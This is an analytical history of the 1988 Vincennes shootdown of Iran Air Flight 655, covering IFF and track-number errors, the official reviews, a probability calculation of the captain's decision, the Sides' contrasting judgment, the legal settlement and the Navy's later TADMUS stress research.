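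When the airliner took off, the supervisor hooked it while the gate lay over Bandar Abbas, and he left it hooked for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved toward the ship on his screen, but the gate stayed behind because an operator had to move it by hand. At the airliner's speed in those first minutes, the gap would have grown to about six to eight miles. A military aircraft at the airfield could then answer a query he thought he was sending to the airliner, which would explain the Mode II reply he announced.

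The flight path made the error easier to make. For the first three minutes, the airliner stayed on almost the same bearing from the ship, with the airfield directly behind it. An antenna pointed at the airliner was therefore also pointed at the airfield, and only the range gate could separate replies from the two.

The curve of the earth would normally hide an aircraft on a runway 47 miles away. On some days, however, the lower atmosphere bends radio waves more sharply than the earth's surface curves. The waves come back down, reflect off the surface and bend down again, so they travel in a shallow layer far beyond the horizon. Fogarty found that this effect, called ducting, was happening on 3 July, and Roberts notes that it let the Vincennes pick up contacts well beyond its normal range.

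Nobody knows which aircraft replied. Fogarty thought it could have been an F-14, an F-4 fighter or a C-130 transport on the ground. Cox considers an F-14 most likely but offers no further evidence. The C-130 took off at about the moment the ship fired its missiles, and its transponder was answering in Mode I with the code 11. Fogarty also suggested that someone reading the indicator might confuse "Mode I, 11" with "Mode II, 1100". This would explain the 06:50 report only if the transport's crew had the transponder on while they waited on the ground.

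A check of the ship's IFF antenna that month also found that one of its sixteen phase shifters, the parts that steer the beam, had no output. The inquiry judged the effect small, although the fault could occasionally have let in replies from outside the main beam. Because the airfield was directly behind the airliner, the antenna could have picked up replies from there even without the fault.

The tapes confirm how long the supervisor kept the contact hooked, but they do not contain the reply he saw. Crist accepted that the ship had received a Mode II reply. He said its source could not be verified, but thought an aircraft on the ground was plausible. Unlike the alternatives, this explanation accounts for a code that appeared on the indicator but never in the main system. It fits less well with the testimony of the operator on the military distress frequency, who remembered a single Mode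 II reply on his own indicator when the aircraft was at 20 miles, more than two minutes later. Either a second stray reply arrived or he misremembered when the first one did.

Crowe did not think the error was critical. He argued that without the F-14 label the contact would have remained "unknown, assumed enemy", and that a Mode III reply would not have cleared it, since an attacker can use that mode or none. Iranian F-4s that threatened American ships during a battle on 18 April 1988 had sent no IFF replies all day. Crist took the label more seriously, writing that it gave the aircraft a "positive, authoritative identification". His view fits the crew's behavior better. Crowe is right that a Mode III reply could not prove the aircraft was harmless, but a crew has reason to ask what an unknown contact is, and few of the men asked after the aircraft was labeled an F-14.

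### Altitude without a direction

The large screen display consisted of four flat screens, each 42 inches square. It showed every contact as a symbol with a line indicating its course and speed, and an operator could attach a label of up to 24 characters. From 06:50, anyone looking at the right screen could see the label "F-14" beside the airliner's symbol. The screens could not display altitude in real time, so they did not show that the airliner was climbing.

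An operator had to hook a contact and find its altitude on his character read-out, which showed only the current value. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, he had to remember an earlier altitude and compare the two while doing his other work.

Some men had so few readings to compare that one misread or misremembered number could make them mistake a climb for a descent. The air controller supervisor remembered a descent based on his third and fourth readings, taken when the aircraft was at 30 miles and then at 15. The combat systems coordinator last checked the altitude at about 22 miles. If the tactical information coordinator swapped range and altitude, as Fogarty suggested he might have, a rising arrow beside the figure would have shown him at once that the aircraft was climbing.

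Rogers's read-out covered only one hooked, or selected, contact at a time, and according to Crist he kept his hook on the boats. Rogers did not normally use the read-out anyway, because he thought his operators were better trained to interpret it. He relied on what he heard for the aircraft's altitude.

The ship's main shared display left out altitude, which Fogarty called one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft had no hostile intent. He wrote that the Navy had designed its tools for telling friend from foe mainly for the open ocean, and that in the Gulf its weapons could often react faster than its sensors could evaluate a contact.

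A smaller fault was that the force air-warfare officer's screen showed the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line, slightly west of its true center. Rogers believed that airliners kept to the center line, so he found it suspicious that the aircraft was 3 or 4 miles away from it. A band drawn to the correct width would have shown Flight 655 plainly inside the airway. The display doesn't fully explain his suspicion, though, because Rogers said his belief came from watching earlier flights.

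The missing altitude trend explains how the mistake could persist better than it explains how the mistake began. No one in the room had a trend display, yet some correctly remembered the aircraft climbing. The force air-warfare officer relied on spoken reports, but a better display could still have shown him the climb on a screen he was already watching.

### One number, two aircraft

American and allied warships shared their radar contacts over a data link called Link 11. This worked only if everyone used the same track number for the same aircraft. Each ship drew new numbers from its own block to avoid duplicates. Rogers told Dotterway that the Vincennes had 4400 to 4576 and the Sides had 3400 to 3576.

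At 06:47 the Vincennes's system gave the airliner the number 4474. In the next minute the Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131, a number that Rogers said was outside that ship's block. The Vincennes's computers matched the two tracks, adopted 4131 and sent a message over the link to drop 4474.

The Navy designed Aegis to do this. The cruiser could follow several hundred contacts and would soon have used up its block of track numbers, so the system recovered one of its own numbers whenever it could use another ship's number instead. It did not alert operators when it did so. The computers also kept an internal number for the airliner that stayed the same from detection to impact, but operators could not see it.

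At 06:51 the British warship Manchester joined the link and reported a friendly strike aircraft, track number 4474, over the Gulf of Oman, 100 to 120 miles to the southeast. According to Rogers, the American destroyer Spruance had happened to assign that number to a Navy A-6 attack jet, and the Manchester passed it on.

During the next minute, an operator on the Vincennes hooked the second 4474. The tapes show that he held the track for five seconds at console FC-1. The track was 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Forty seconds later it dropped out of the system. The U.S. Department of Defense timeline shows that the same console had held the airliner under the number 4474 at 06:47 and 06:48, so its operator may have called up a number he remembered.

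The rest of the account comes from Rogers, who said he asked, "What is 4474 doing?" when the airliner was about 20 miles away. Someone in the CIC typed the four digits on a keypad instead of selecting the symbol on the screen. Neither man knew that the airliner's track number had changed to 4131. The system called up the A-6, which now had the number 4474 and was descending and gaining speed as its crew checked in with a Navy radar plane. The operator reported an aircraft descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots, and Rogers took this to mean the contact approaching his ship. Operators at other consoles then reported a descent too.

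Cox's 2018 history for the Navy repeats the exchange as fact and calls the answer "true, but for the wrong aircraft". Fogarty's timeline records the renaming, the reuse and the five-second hook, but not the question or the answer.

### Dotterway's reconstruction

Dotterway, an Air Force captain, interviewed Rogers several times in 1991 and 1992 and tried to test his account against the numbers in Fogarty's report. She collected 15 entries from the ship's system and 18 recalled by twelve crew members, then plotted altitude against range and time. She used a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how closely each set of points followed a straight line. A value near either end means a close fit, and a value near 0 means almost none.

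| Data | Entries | Variables | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| System record, including the second 4474 | 15 | Altitude and range | −0.293 |
| System record without it | 14 | Altitude and range | −0.997 |
| All crew memories | 18 | Altitude and time | −0.488 |
| Memories that differed most from the record | 9 | Altitude and time | −0.842 |
| The same memories plus the second 4474 | 10 | Altitude and time | −0.899 |

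The first two rows show that the second 4474 was not the airliner. Nobody disputes that, without that point, the system data form an almost perfect line, with altitude rising as the aircraft came closer.

Her main argument rests on the other rows. She compared each memory with the record and found that seven matched it to within 2,000 feet and 3 miles. She removed those and two more that seemed out of place to her. The remaining nine memories, from eight men, formed a descending line, and the second 4474 fitted neatly at its upper end. Since one aircraft cannot climb and descend at the same time, she concluded that the crew had been following two, and that the other was "emphatically" the A-6.

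The method cannot support that conclusion. Memories of a descent will form a descending line whether the men saw a second aircraft or misremembered the first. Dotterway also removed the memories that matched the airliner, which guaranteed that the rest would not match it. She acknowledged that memory could be biased, that investigators had estimated the order of some events, and that Fogarty often did not say which instrument a man had taken his number from. The last limitation is crucial because a number that a man heard from a colleague is not evidence of which aircraft was on his own screen.

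The line also depends heavily on one entry, from the operator on the military distress frequency. He remembered 12,000 feet at 25 miles, much higher than any of the other eight entries, but his own recorded warnings contradict that. Without his entry, the coefficient calculated from her table weakens from −0.842 to about −0.46. Two other entries probably describe the falling wreckage.

Her evidence on speed is better. The operator on the civil distress frequency, who had correctly remembered an altitude of 10,500 feet, also recalled 7,800 feet and 450 knots at about the time the Sides broke in with its warning. The identification supervisor remembered 445 knots. Both speeds are within 3 knots of the one recorded for the second track numbered 4474.

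| Source | Speed (knots) | Altitude (feet) | Range (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil distress operator's memory | 450 | 7,800 | 15 |
| Identification supervisor's memory | 445 | 7,800 | 11 |
| Second 4474, recorded | 448 | 11,900 | 110 |
| Flight 655, recorded | 382 | 12,000 | 14 |

Swapping range and altitude would not have produced a speed of 450 knots. That speed matches the A-6's, so someone may well have read it out from the A-6's track. But the read-out for the A-6 would also have shown a range of 110 miles, a bearing to the southeast instead of the north, and an identification as friendly. The men who remembered these speeds placed the aircraft 11 and 15 miles away.

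The theory can still be right if one operator said the altitude and speed aloud and his listeners assumed they belonged to the approaching contact. Rogers described something like that. But in that case the eight men did not read the A-6's data from their own consoles, as Dotterway thought they probably had, and most of her data points record what the men had heard.

The two speeds may not be independent either. The speed, altitude and wrong Mode III code in the ship's 16:30 report all match the identification supervisor's memory. The report's bearing of 5 degrees and range of 9 miles fit the airliner, so whoever assembled it combined the airliner's real position with a speed the airliner never reached.

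### Whether the jet's data misled the crew

Fogarty concluded that no mix-up of tracks had occurred on the link, because no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at once. This does not address Rogers's theory, which concerns 4474, a number that two aircraft used one after the other. Rogers maintained that he and others had briefed the inquiry on the track numbers. Roberts found that the information never fully entered the inquiry's report, which may explain why its conclusion does not address the reuse of 4474.

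Timing is the more serious objection. The timeline places the five-second hook between the airliner's positions at 25 and 22 miles, which means not much later than 06:52:25. The tactical information coordinator's reports of descent came after about 06:53:45. By then, no console could have displayed the A-6's altitude, because the system had already dropped the track, even if the hook came as late as 06:52:59.

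The hook coincides with the earliest descents anyone remembered. The operator on the military distress frequency testified that the aircraft began losing altitude between 25 and 20 miles, and that he announced this on another internal circuit without giving a track number. The missile system supervisor also remembered it falling at 20 miles. A stray altitude figure could have given this impression even if the A-6 was flying level. A man who heard "twelve thousand" and then read the airliner's true altitude of 10,000 feet would have concluded that it had dropped 2,000 feet. The display showed no altitude trend, so he could have caught the mistake only by looking again.

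This is the most plausible way the reused number could have contributed, but it cannot explain the later reports. The coordinator who made them was the man most responsible for the belief that the aircraft was descending, yet he testified that he had noticed the change to 4131 when the plane was still more than 30 miles away. At 15 miles he still had roughly the right altitude.

The evidence for Rogers's part in the story has gaps. According to Fogarty, Rogers learned of a possible threat at about 06:50:25, when the airliner had been track 4131 for well over a minute. He could have picked up the old number earlier, or from someone who still used it, but no record shows that he did. His account is the only evidence that the A-6 was descending, because the tapes give only one altitude for it. The explanation also favored him, and he reviewed Dotterway's chapter on the events, including her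 summary of his account, before she finished the thesis.

Gaps in the ship's records leave some room for him to be right. He, his air-warfare adviser or the tactical action officer, who was directing the surface fight, could have hooked the second 4474 without leaving a trace. The operator at FC-1 might have settled the matter, but Fogarty's report doesn't include what the operator remembered seeing. Five seconds is enough time to read out the track's speed, or to notice its range of 110 miles and unhook it.

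The renaming, the reuse and the hook all happened. Whether anyone answered Rogers with the A-6's data is unproven, much as the medical officers had no witness to scenario fulfillment. Dotterway called the track number one small piece of a complex puzzle. Three years later, in the abstract of *The Vincennes Incident*, Roberts and Dotterway (1995) were more cautious, calling the swap "one possible explanation" and asking how far it could have been a factor.

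### The changes recommended in 1988

Fogarty asked the chief of naval operations, the Navy's senior officer, to consider two changes to the equipment. One would let the large screen display altitude. The other would make the IFF range gate follow a hooked contact automatically, so that an operator could no longer leave the gate at the contact's old position. He also wanted the Navy to review how it taught operators to use the indicator's settings, and to find out why the internal voice circuits had deteriorated under heavy use.

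Crowe went further and proposed that the large screen show whether a contact was "ascending" or "descending". Displaying the altitude as a number would have saved the crew from hooking the contact, but they would still have had to remember the previous number. Crowe's proposal would have removed that step too. He and Carlucci had watched a partial reconstruction of the shootdown at an Aegis mock-up on Wallops Island. He thought a captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest, on a screen that he and his assistants could read without looking back and forth between displays. He recommended more "human engineering" of the system for rapid decisions.

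Neither man proposed an alert for a changed track number. Fogarty had concluded that no mix-up occurred, so he had no reason to ask for one. But reusing 4474 was a hazard whether or not it misled anyone that morning, because an operator who types an old number can get believable data about the wrong aircraft.

Crist approved the equipment recommendations, Crowe supported them, and on 19 August Carlucci sent the report to the secretary of the Navy for action. The wording committed the Navy to little, since Fogarty had asked it only to "reassess" the large screen and "investigate" the range gate. Navy researchers later tested redesigned displays in the laboratory. But Dotterway listed the recommendations in 1992 without saying whether the Navy had carried out any of them, and Cox does not mention them in his history, so it remains unclear which of these changes reached the ships.

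## Whether the captain could have decided otherwise

Three senior officers, Fogarty, Crist and Crowe, reviewed Rogers's decision in the summer of 1988 and cleared him. They agreed that a captain who believed an F-14 was diving at his ship was right to fire. They disagreed about whether correct information would have changed Rogers's decision.

In the U.S. Department of Defense report, Fogarty wrote that Rogers had acted prudently and that nobody in the Navy had been negligent. But he thought Rogers "might not have engaged" if the ship's computer system had been his only source. Crist also called the decision correct given the information Rogers had. He wrote that the force air-warfare officer's last report, that the aircraft was rapidly descending toward the ship, "may have been pivotal".

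Crowe thought the errors had probably changed nothing. He listed problems that Rogers "could not control or discount": the gun battle, an aircraft from a military airfield flying straight at the ship, no identifiable radar signals, no answer to the warnings and very little time. In Crowe's view, Rogers had every right to suspect that the aircraft was helping the boats until someone proved otherwise, and "the proof never came". Crowe added that a plane at 13,000 feet and 9 miles away could still attack before it reached the ship. When Rogers brought the Vincennes home, he admitted that his crew had made mistakes but said that "no particular mistake was critical", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Crew That Downed Iran Airliner Returns*.

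Rogers's behavior seems to support Crist. He held fire at 20 miles despite the F-14 report, and the main new evidence after that was the reported descent. But he also had less time left to decide, and waiting was much less risky at 20 miles than near 10. A captain might therefore have waited at first and then fired without changing his opinion of the aircraft at all.

### A worked calculation

A rough calculation shows what each of the three officers would have to assume. It estimates how sure a captain should be before he fires and how sure the evidence could have made him.

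Let *p* be the chance that the aircraft is attacking. If the captain fires, he makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*. If he holds fire, he makes a mistake with probability *p*. Firing has the lower expected cost when *p* × (cost of a missed attack) is greater than (1 − *p*) × (cost of a wrong shot). Rearranged, he should fire when

*p* > cost of a wrong shot / (cost of a wrong shot + cost of a missed attack).

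Mistakenly shooting down the airliner would kill 290 people. Counting only lives, the captain should fire if the probability of an attack is high enough that firing would lead to fewer expected deaths than holding fire. An Iraqi jet had killed 37 men on the American frigate Stark in 1987. If a hit on the Vincennes would kill as many, the threshold is 290/(290 + 37) = 0.89. If the ship would sink with the loss of its entire crew, assumed to be 330, the threshold is 290/(290 + 330) = 0.47.

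Both figures rest on two simplifying assumptions. The first is that an attack succeeds whenever the captain holds fire. If the ship's close-range defenses had an even chance of stopping the attacker, the threshold for losing the ship would rise to 0.64. The second is that any aircraft that is not attacking is a full airliner, but an F-14 on a harmless patrol carries two men. If a harmless aircraft was equally likely to be a patrolling F-14 or the Airbus, a wrong shot would kill an average of 146 people, and the threshold for losing the ship would fall to 0.31.

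Weighing the evidence requires an initial estimate of the chance that an aircraft is attacking, before considering how it behaves. One basis for this estimate is the 150 challenges that American ships issued to aircraft in the month before the shootdown. The last confirmed Iranian air attack on shipping was on 2 February, so none of those aircraft was attacking. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for events that have not yet happened, adds one imaginary attack and one imaginary harmless flight to the record, which gives a chance of 1/152, or about 0.7%.

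The share of challenges that went to Iranian military planes is not a good estimate of the chance that an aircraft was attacking, because ships challenge aircraft that already look military, and a military aircraft is not necessarily attacking.

The 0.7% figure comes mostly from quiet days, but there was a battle on 3 July. During the earlier battle between American and Iranian forces, on 18 April, eleven Iranian F-4s had taken off from Bandar Abbas, and one kept closing on an American warship despite repeated warnings until the ship fired and damaged it. The airfield's traffic suggests a higher starting chance. The report lists ten civilian flights for 3 July, but several are legs of the same flight, so they amount to six takeoffs. At the rates it gives for June, fighters flew about three patrols a day, so about one takeoff in three would be a fighter. Assuming that one fighter in three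 would attack during a battle, the chance that an aircraft taking off would attack is about 11%, rounded here to 10%. A third starting point, 50%, represents a captain who thinks that any aircraft flying toward the battle is as likely to attack as not.

The odds of an attack are the chance that the aircraft is attacking divided by the chance that it is not. Each piece of evidence multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the aircraft were attacking than if it were harmless. All the multipliers below are assumptions, since nobody has measured them.

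| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Starting at 0.7% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying straight at the ship | 1.5 | 1.0% | 14% | 60% |
| No answer to the warnings | 2 | 1.9% | 25% | 75% |
| Late, low and off the center of the airway | 2 | 3.8% | 40% | 86% |
| No fighter radar signals | 1/3 | 1.3% | 18% | 67% |
| False Mode II report | 10 | 12% | 69% | 95% |
| False report of a descent | 5 | 40% | 92% | 99% |
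| Both false reports removed, true climb added | 1/4 | 0.3% | 5% | 33% |

The last row is calculated from the fourth row, which comes before the false reports. The first multiplier is small because the Vincennes was about a mile from the center line of the airway, so an ordinary airliner would also have flown almost straight at it. The second is small because airliners often failed to answer too. The absence of radar signals counts against an attack because F-14s could fly with their radar off but usually had no reason to. Crowe, however, listed this absence among Rogers's problems. The table treats a Mode III reply as neutral, as Crowe did.

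If the captain starts from a 10% chance of an attack, correct information lowers it to 5%, far below either threshold for firing. The false Mode II report, which led to the F-14 label, instead raises it to 69%. That is enough to fire if he fears losing the ship, but not if he expects a hit like the one on the Stark. The false report of a descent then raises the chance to 92%, just past the higher threshold. Crist's view that the descent report was pivotal therefore fits a captain who expected a hit like the Stark's, but not one who feared losing the ship.

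Crowe's view holds only if the starting chance that the aircraft was an attacker is higher. If it is 50%, the accurate evidence other than altitude raises it to 67%, and a captain who feared losing his ship would fire. Including the climb lowers it to 33%, and he would hold fire. For Crowe to be right with the climb included, the starting chance would have to be above 64%, or the climb would have to be weaker evidence. If an attacker were half as likely as a harmless aircraft to climb, instead of a quarter as likely, a 50% starting chance would end at 50%, slightly above the lower threshold. Crowe was right that a climbing aircraft could attack, but the chance that this one was attacking depends on how often an attacker would climb while approaching.

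Fogarty's suggestion is the best supported. With the computer's data alone, none of the three starting points reaches either threshold, although the 50% case is close enough that a different multiplier would change the result.

The table also treats each report as separate evidence, which probably overstates the case for firing. If men who believed the aircraft was an F-14 were more likely to report a descent, as the medical officers thought, the second report partly repeated the first. With a multiplier of 2 instead of 5 for the second report, the case that starts at 10% ends at 82% and no longer passes the higher threshold. Rogers heard the reports from people he trusted and had little chance to find out whether one had led to the other. The table also leaves out the call of "possible COMAIR" that he heard from an officer, which should have lowered his estimate.

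### The view from the Sides

Commander David Carlson, captain of the frigate Sides, faced much the same question and reached the opposite conclusion. He too started with the wrong information, because his tactical action officer told him that the Vincennes had identified the contact as an F-14.

The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, a critical account based partly on interviews with Carlson, describes what he did next. He saw on the console that the aircraft was at about 3,000 feet and 350 knots. He asked whether it was giving off radar signals and whether anyone had reached it by radio, and was told no to both. He then ordered his crew to illuminate it with fire-control radar, which in his experience made Iranian military pilots turn for home, but the aircraft kept coming. When he looked again, it was higher and faster, and he told his surprised tactical action officer that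 it was not a threat. His reasons were that it was climbing, slow, silent and well within range of his missiles, and that he knew of no case of an F-14 attacking a ship.

Fogarty's 1988 timeline lists nearly the same reasons Carlson gave years later: how far from the Sides the aircraft would pass, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the missing radar signals and the lack of precedent. Even so, Carlson gave his statement after he knew the aircraft was an airliner, so he may have remembered being more certain than he was.

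By his own account, Carlson thought the aircraft might well be an F-14 and still judged it harmless, although Cox writes that he assessed it as a civilian airliner. Carlson could accept the F-14 label without concluding that the aircraft was attacking. If the chance of an attack starts at 10%, applying the same multipliers for the label, the radio silence, the missing radar signals and the climb brings it to about 16%.

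Carlson's position was easier. The aircraft was not coming toward him, so if he was wrong, any missile would probably hit someone else's ship. He was not fighting a battle, so he had time to check the console himself more than once. Nobody told him that the aircraft was descending. Experience in the Gulf probably explains less of the difference between the two captains, because Carlson had joined his ship only about five weeks earlier.

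Communication was also poor aboard the Sides. The two men who identified the aircraft as a "haj" flight, the crews' name for the regular service across the Gulf, remembered telling the tactical action officer, but he did not recall hearing it. Carlson learned of the identification only after the missiles had hit. When he heard the Vincennes announce that it would fire at 20 miles, he was astonished and went through his reasons again. Then he began to doubt himself, because the cruiser had Aegis and an intelligence team and he thought Rogers must know something he did not.

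Carlson later blamed himself for this. In a September 1989 article in *Proceedings*, the Naval Institute's magazine, he wrote that he "did not think to push for a reevaluation" of the aircraft's IFF reply, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*. The surface commander had placed the Sides under Rogers's tactical control about three minutes before Rogers fired. Asking the frigate about the contact's altitude could have exposed the error, but neither captain raised the subject.

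### Whether the ship created its own time pressure

Carlson's article challenged the gun battle itself, which the argument so far has taken as given. In his view, Rogers had started it in response to what might have been only warning shots at the helicopter. Carlson wrote that officers in the Gulf had nicknamed the Vincennes "Robo Cruiser" for its consistently aggressive behavior, and he guessed that its crew wanted a chance to show what Aegis could do.

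The main earlier example was on 2 June, the second day of the cruiser's first patrol. An Iranian frigate had stopped a merchant ship to search it for war material, which international law allowed. Captain Robert Hattan, whom Carlson was about to replace on the Sides, said Rogers ordered him to position his ship about 1,500 yards behind the frigate. Hattan objected that this would inflame the situation. Headquarters agreed, released the Sides from Rogers's control and told the Vincennes to back off and watch. In his memoir, Rogers described the incident as cautious and dated it 14 June, though he later accepted that the date was wrong.

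The evidence about Rogers's character is mixed. The Los Angeles Times' *Ship's Captain Discounted Threat on Arrival in Gulf* reports that in May he told reporters that Iran posed "a low-level threat" and that Americans did not consider the Iranians an enemy. Carlson had reasons to blame the Vincennes, since he had failed to challenge its decision. The U.S. Naval Institute account also quotes a letter from an analyst who said Rogers had broken the rules of engagement, the orders on when a ship may use force, in training wargames, but it does not name the analyst, who sent the letter more than a year after the shootdown. But Cox, writing as the Navy's historian, reports that Rogers had repeatedly lobbied Less for a more active role than air defense.

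The record of that morning is more useful than opinions about Rogers's temperament. The helicopter pilot had orders to stay at least four miles from the Iranian boats. The pilot told investigators under oath that he had gone within two or three miles of them, but later denied it in a letter to Newsweek. Rogers still headed north at high speed after the helicopter was out of danger. He told one interviewer that he wanted the helicopter back under the protection of his missiles, and told a newspaper that radio contact failed beyond 15 miles. The first explanation is weak because the helicopter was already within range of the missiles and could fly away three times as fast as the ship could approach.

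A Navy camera crew on the bridge filmed the cruiser passing one Iranian boat that was apparently stopped in the water, and another whose crew were relaxing on deck. The rest of the sequence, in Zulu time, is short:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:39 | Rogers asks to fire, reporting that the boats are closing |
| about 06:40 | The Vincennes crosses into Iranian waters |
| 06:41 | Headquarters gives permission |
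| 06:42 | The boats turn toward the American ships |
| 06:43 | The Vincennes and Montgomery open fire |
| 06:47 | Flight 655 takes off |

The 06:42 entry matters most. In his 1988 review, Crowe wrote that two boats turned toward the ships and that the Americans took this as hostile intent, got permission to fire, and opened fire. Four years later he told the House Armed Services Committee that the boats had turned at "time 42", a minute after permission came. If that is right, the turn cannot have been the reason for the request. The U.S. Naval Institute account concludes from the ship's data that the boats were heading for the safety of their own waters while the Americans chased them.

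Fogarty's report supports Rogers on other points. The surface commander had sent the Vincennes north, so Rogers had a reason to be in the area. The boats had come within about 4 miles, and the Montgomery's captain thought two of them were closing. Rogers testified that he had been ready to break off and changed his mind only when the boats approached. Fogarty found that Rogers had applied the rules of engagement correctly. This evidence conflicts with the view that the Vincennes was simply chasing the boats, but settling how threatening they were before 06:42 would require the full track of each boat.

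### The entry into Iranian waters

Iran claimed the sea out to 12 miles from its coast. American rules generally barred ships from those waters, but allowed a captain to pursue an attacker into them if the attacker still posed an imminent threat. Rogers could cite the shots fired near his helicopter, but the claim that small boats several miles from his ship still posed an imminent threat is much harder to defend. Cox says that entering Iranian waters violated standing orders and that Less did not know the cruiser was there when he gave permission to fire.

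The public learned about the crossing mainly from a joint investigation by Newsweek and ABC News in July 1992. According to IRE (2022), an association of investigative journalists, Newsweek used its cover story, "Sea of Lies", to accuse the Reagan and Bush administrations of a cover-up and said the Navy had been fighting a secret war with Iran.

Crowe, by then retired, responded to Newsweek at a House hearing on 21 July 1992, dismissing its "patently false charges of cover-up" and calling its evidence slim. He also conceded that the Aegis tapes showed, to the second, when the Vincennes entered Iranian waters. He argued that the ship could do so under the right of innocent passage, which lets a vessel cross another country's waters peacefully. That right does not easily cover a warship chasing gunboats. Rogers went on denying the crossing. "At no time were we in Iranian territorial waters,"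 he told an interviewer, and on television he called the dispute "a problem of semantics".

Crowe's concession supports part of the charge against the government, which had said publicly in 1988 that the ship was in international waters. Vice President George Bush had also told the United Nations that the Vincennes was helping a merchant ship in distress, although no merchant ship had asked for help that morning. This evidence does not show that anyone knowingly shot down an airliner or prove the larger claim of a secret war, which would need evidence from well beyond this battle.

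According to the U.S. Naval Institute account, Rogers ran at top speed for 30 minutes before the battle and could have gained time by slowing down. At 30 knots, the ship would have covered 15 nautical miles. If it had been heading straight for Bandar Abbas, staying where it was instead would have given Rogers another 2 minutes 22 seconds before the airliner came equally close. Added to the 3 minutes 40 seconds Fogarty measured, that would have given him about six minutes. This is an upper estimate because the ship did not steer straight for the airfield.

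Avoiding the battle would have helped more than the extra minutes. Without it, Rogers could have watched the air picture himself, and he would have had much less reason to connect an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas with an attack on his ship. In the calculation, the battle justifies starting with a 10% or 50% chance of an attack instead of 0.7%. From 0.7%, the two false reports together raise the chance only to 40%, which is still below the threshold for firing when the entire ship could be lost.

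This weakens Crowe's defense, which lists the gun battle first among the things Rogers could not control. Rogers did not control whether Iranian boats fired near his helicopter, but he had considerable control over whether to pursue them. He denied that he had gone looking for trouble: "We weren't leaning on our toes trying to create a problem." Even if that is true, his decisions before 06:43 left him much less able to correct his crew's mistakes ten minutes later.

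### Iran's court case and the absence of punishment

On 19 August 1988, the day the Pentagon released its findings, the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the United States had told Iran it would offer compensation to the victims' families. A settlement with Iran took more than seven years.

Iran was dissatisfied with the International Civil Aviation Organization's response and sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, at first under two aviation treaties, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016). The court listed the case on 17 May 1989, as recorded in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*. The written arguments of 1991 and 1992 dealt with preliminary objections, which concern whether a court should hear a case.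 The judges never decided whether the shootdown was lawful.

The United States and Iran settled on 9 February 1996, and the International Court of Justice removed the case from its list on 22 February. In the court's *Settlement Agreement*, the two governments noted that the United States had called the shootdown a "terrible human tragedy" and expressed "deep regret". The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million over the airliner without admitting liability. The money was part of a wider settlement worth $131.8 million, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996).

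The Navy punished nobody. The Los Angeles Times reported that Navy investigators had recommended a letter of censure for Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig, who coordinated the ship's anti-aircraft systems and was apparently the force air-warfare officer Crist had criticized. Carlucci and Crowe overruled them. Cox, by contrast, writes that Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action.

At the 1992 hearing, a congressman asked Crowe whether he found any fault with Rogers. Crowe replied that he had found no "malperformance of a criminal nature". This was a narrow answer, because the Navy can hold a captain accountable for mistakes that are not crimes, though it did not do so with Rogers. Carlson had told investigators that the two ships had enough information between them to prevent the shootdown. He believed the investigators avoided the point because blaming him would have meant blaming Rogers,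 and then Less for letting Rogers fight the boats.

Rogers stayed in command of the Vincennes and received the Legion of Merit, a senior military decoration, at the end of his tour. The crews of the Vincennes and the Montgomery received combat action ribbons. Rogers retired in August 1991.

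## The Navy's experiments on decisions under stress, 1990–1998

In 1988 General Crist asked for simulated battles in which researchers could measure how overload affects a crew. The Navy then paid for a research program that did much of this, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which began around 1990 and ran for most of the decade. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) traces the program to the shootdown and to the congressional investigation's suggestion that emotional stress had played a part. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) adds a second origin, the attack on the Stark, whose captain had decided not to fire at an approaching jet. The researchers therefore wanted to prevent two opposite mistakes, and a remedy for one could easily make the other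 more common.

A Navy laboratory in San Diego studied a ship's two most senior decision-makers, the captain and the tactical action officer, and designed displays for them. Another Navy laboratory, in Orlando, worked on training. Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas set out the training plan in a paper published with the proceedings in *The 27th International Applied Military Psychology Symposium* (Collyer, 1992). They proposed to make crews so competent that stress would do less damage, to expose them to stress in practice, and to find the skills that stress damages most and concentrate on those. They also needed better ways to score a team, because telling a crew that two members stopped passing information helps it more than telling it that it failed.

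### The mock-up

The San Diego laboratory built a small imitation of an Aegis cruiser's CIC with six networked personal computers (Hutchins and Kowalski, *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, 1993). The computers stood in for the consoles of the captain, the tactical action officer, the air-warfare coordinator, the identification supervisor, the tactical information coordinator and an electronic-warfare supervisor, who identifies aircraft and ships by their radar signals.

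The scenarios were set in the Persian Gulf. The researchers varied the workload, through the number of contacts, and how ambiguous the contacts were. Countries that began as friendly had reasons to change sides, and both friendly and hostile forces used Western equipment, so knowing an aircraft's type wasn't enough to identify whose it was. One or more contacts of unknown origin approached the ship and ignored its warnings.

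The aircraft eventually flew away, as most aircraft do in real encounters. This made the scenarios realistic but hard to score, because no outcome proved a team right or wrong. The researchers scored the process instead, including whether a team had used all its sources of information and told its headquarters what was happening. But they could not score every useful action. For example, a captain can test an aircraft's intentions by turning his ship and watching whether the aircraft turns too. Only one pilot team tried this, and Hutchins and Kowalski saw no fair way to mark the others down.

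Ten teams each went through three scenarios in the pilot sessions, and observers counted 148 errors, about five per run. The most common error was losing the tactical picture, which happened 33 times, 18 of them in a single scenario. In 21 cases, a team failed to act on information that one of its members had passed on. In one run, the team repeatedly gave a neutral aircraft's track number when they meant a hostile aircraft's, including when issuing orders.

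These counts don't show how much harm workload or ambiguity did. The teams seemed to improve as they got used to the equipment, so a scenario's error count may depend partly on when the team played it.

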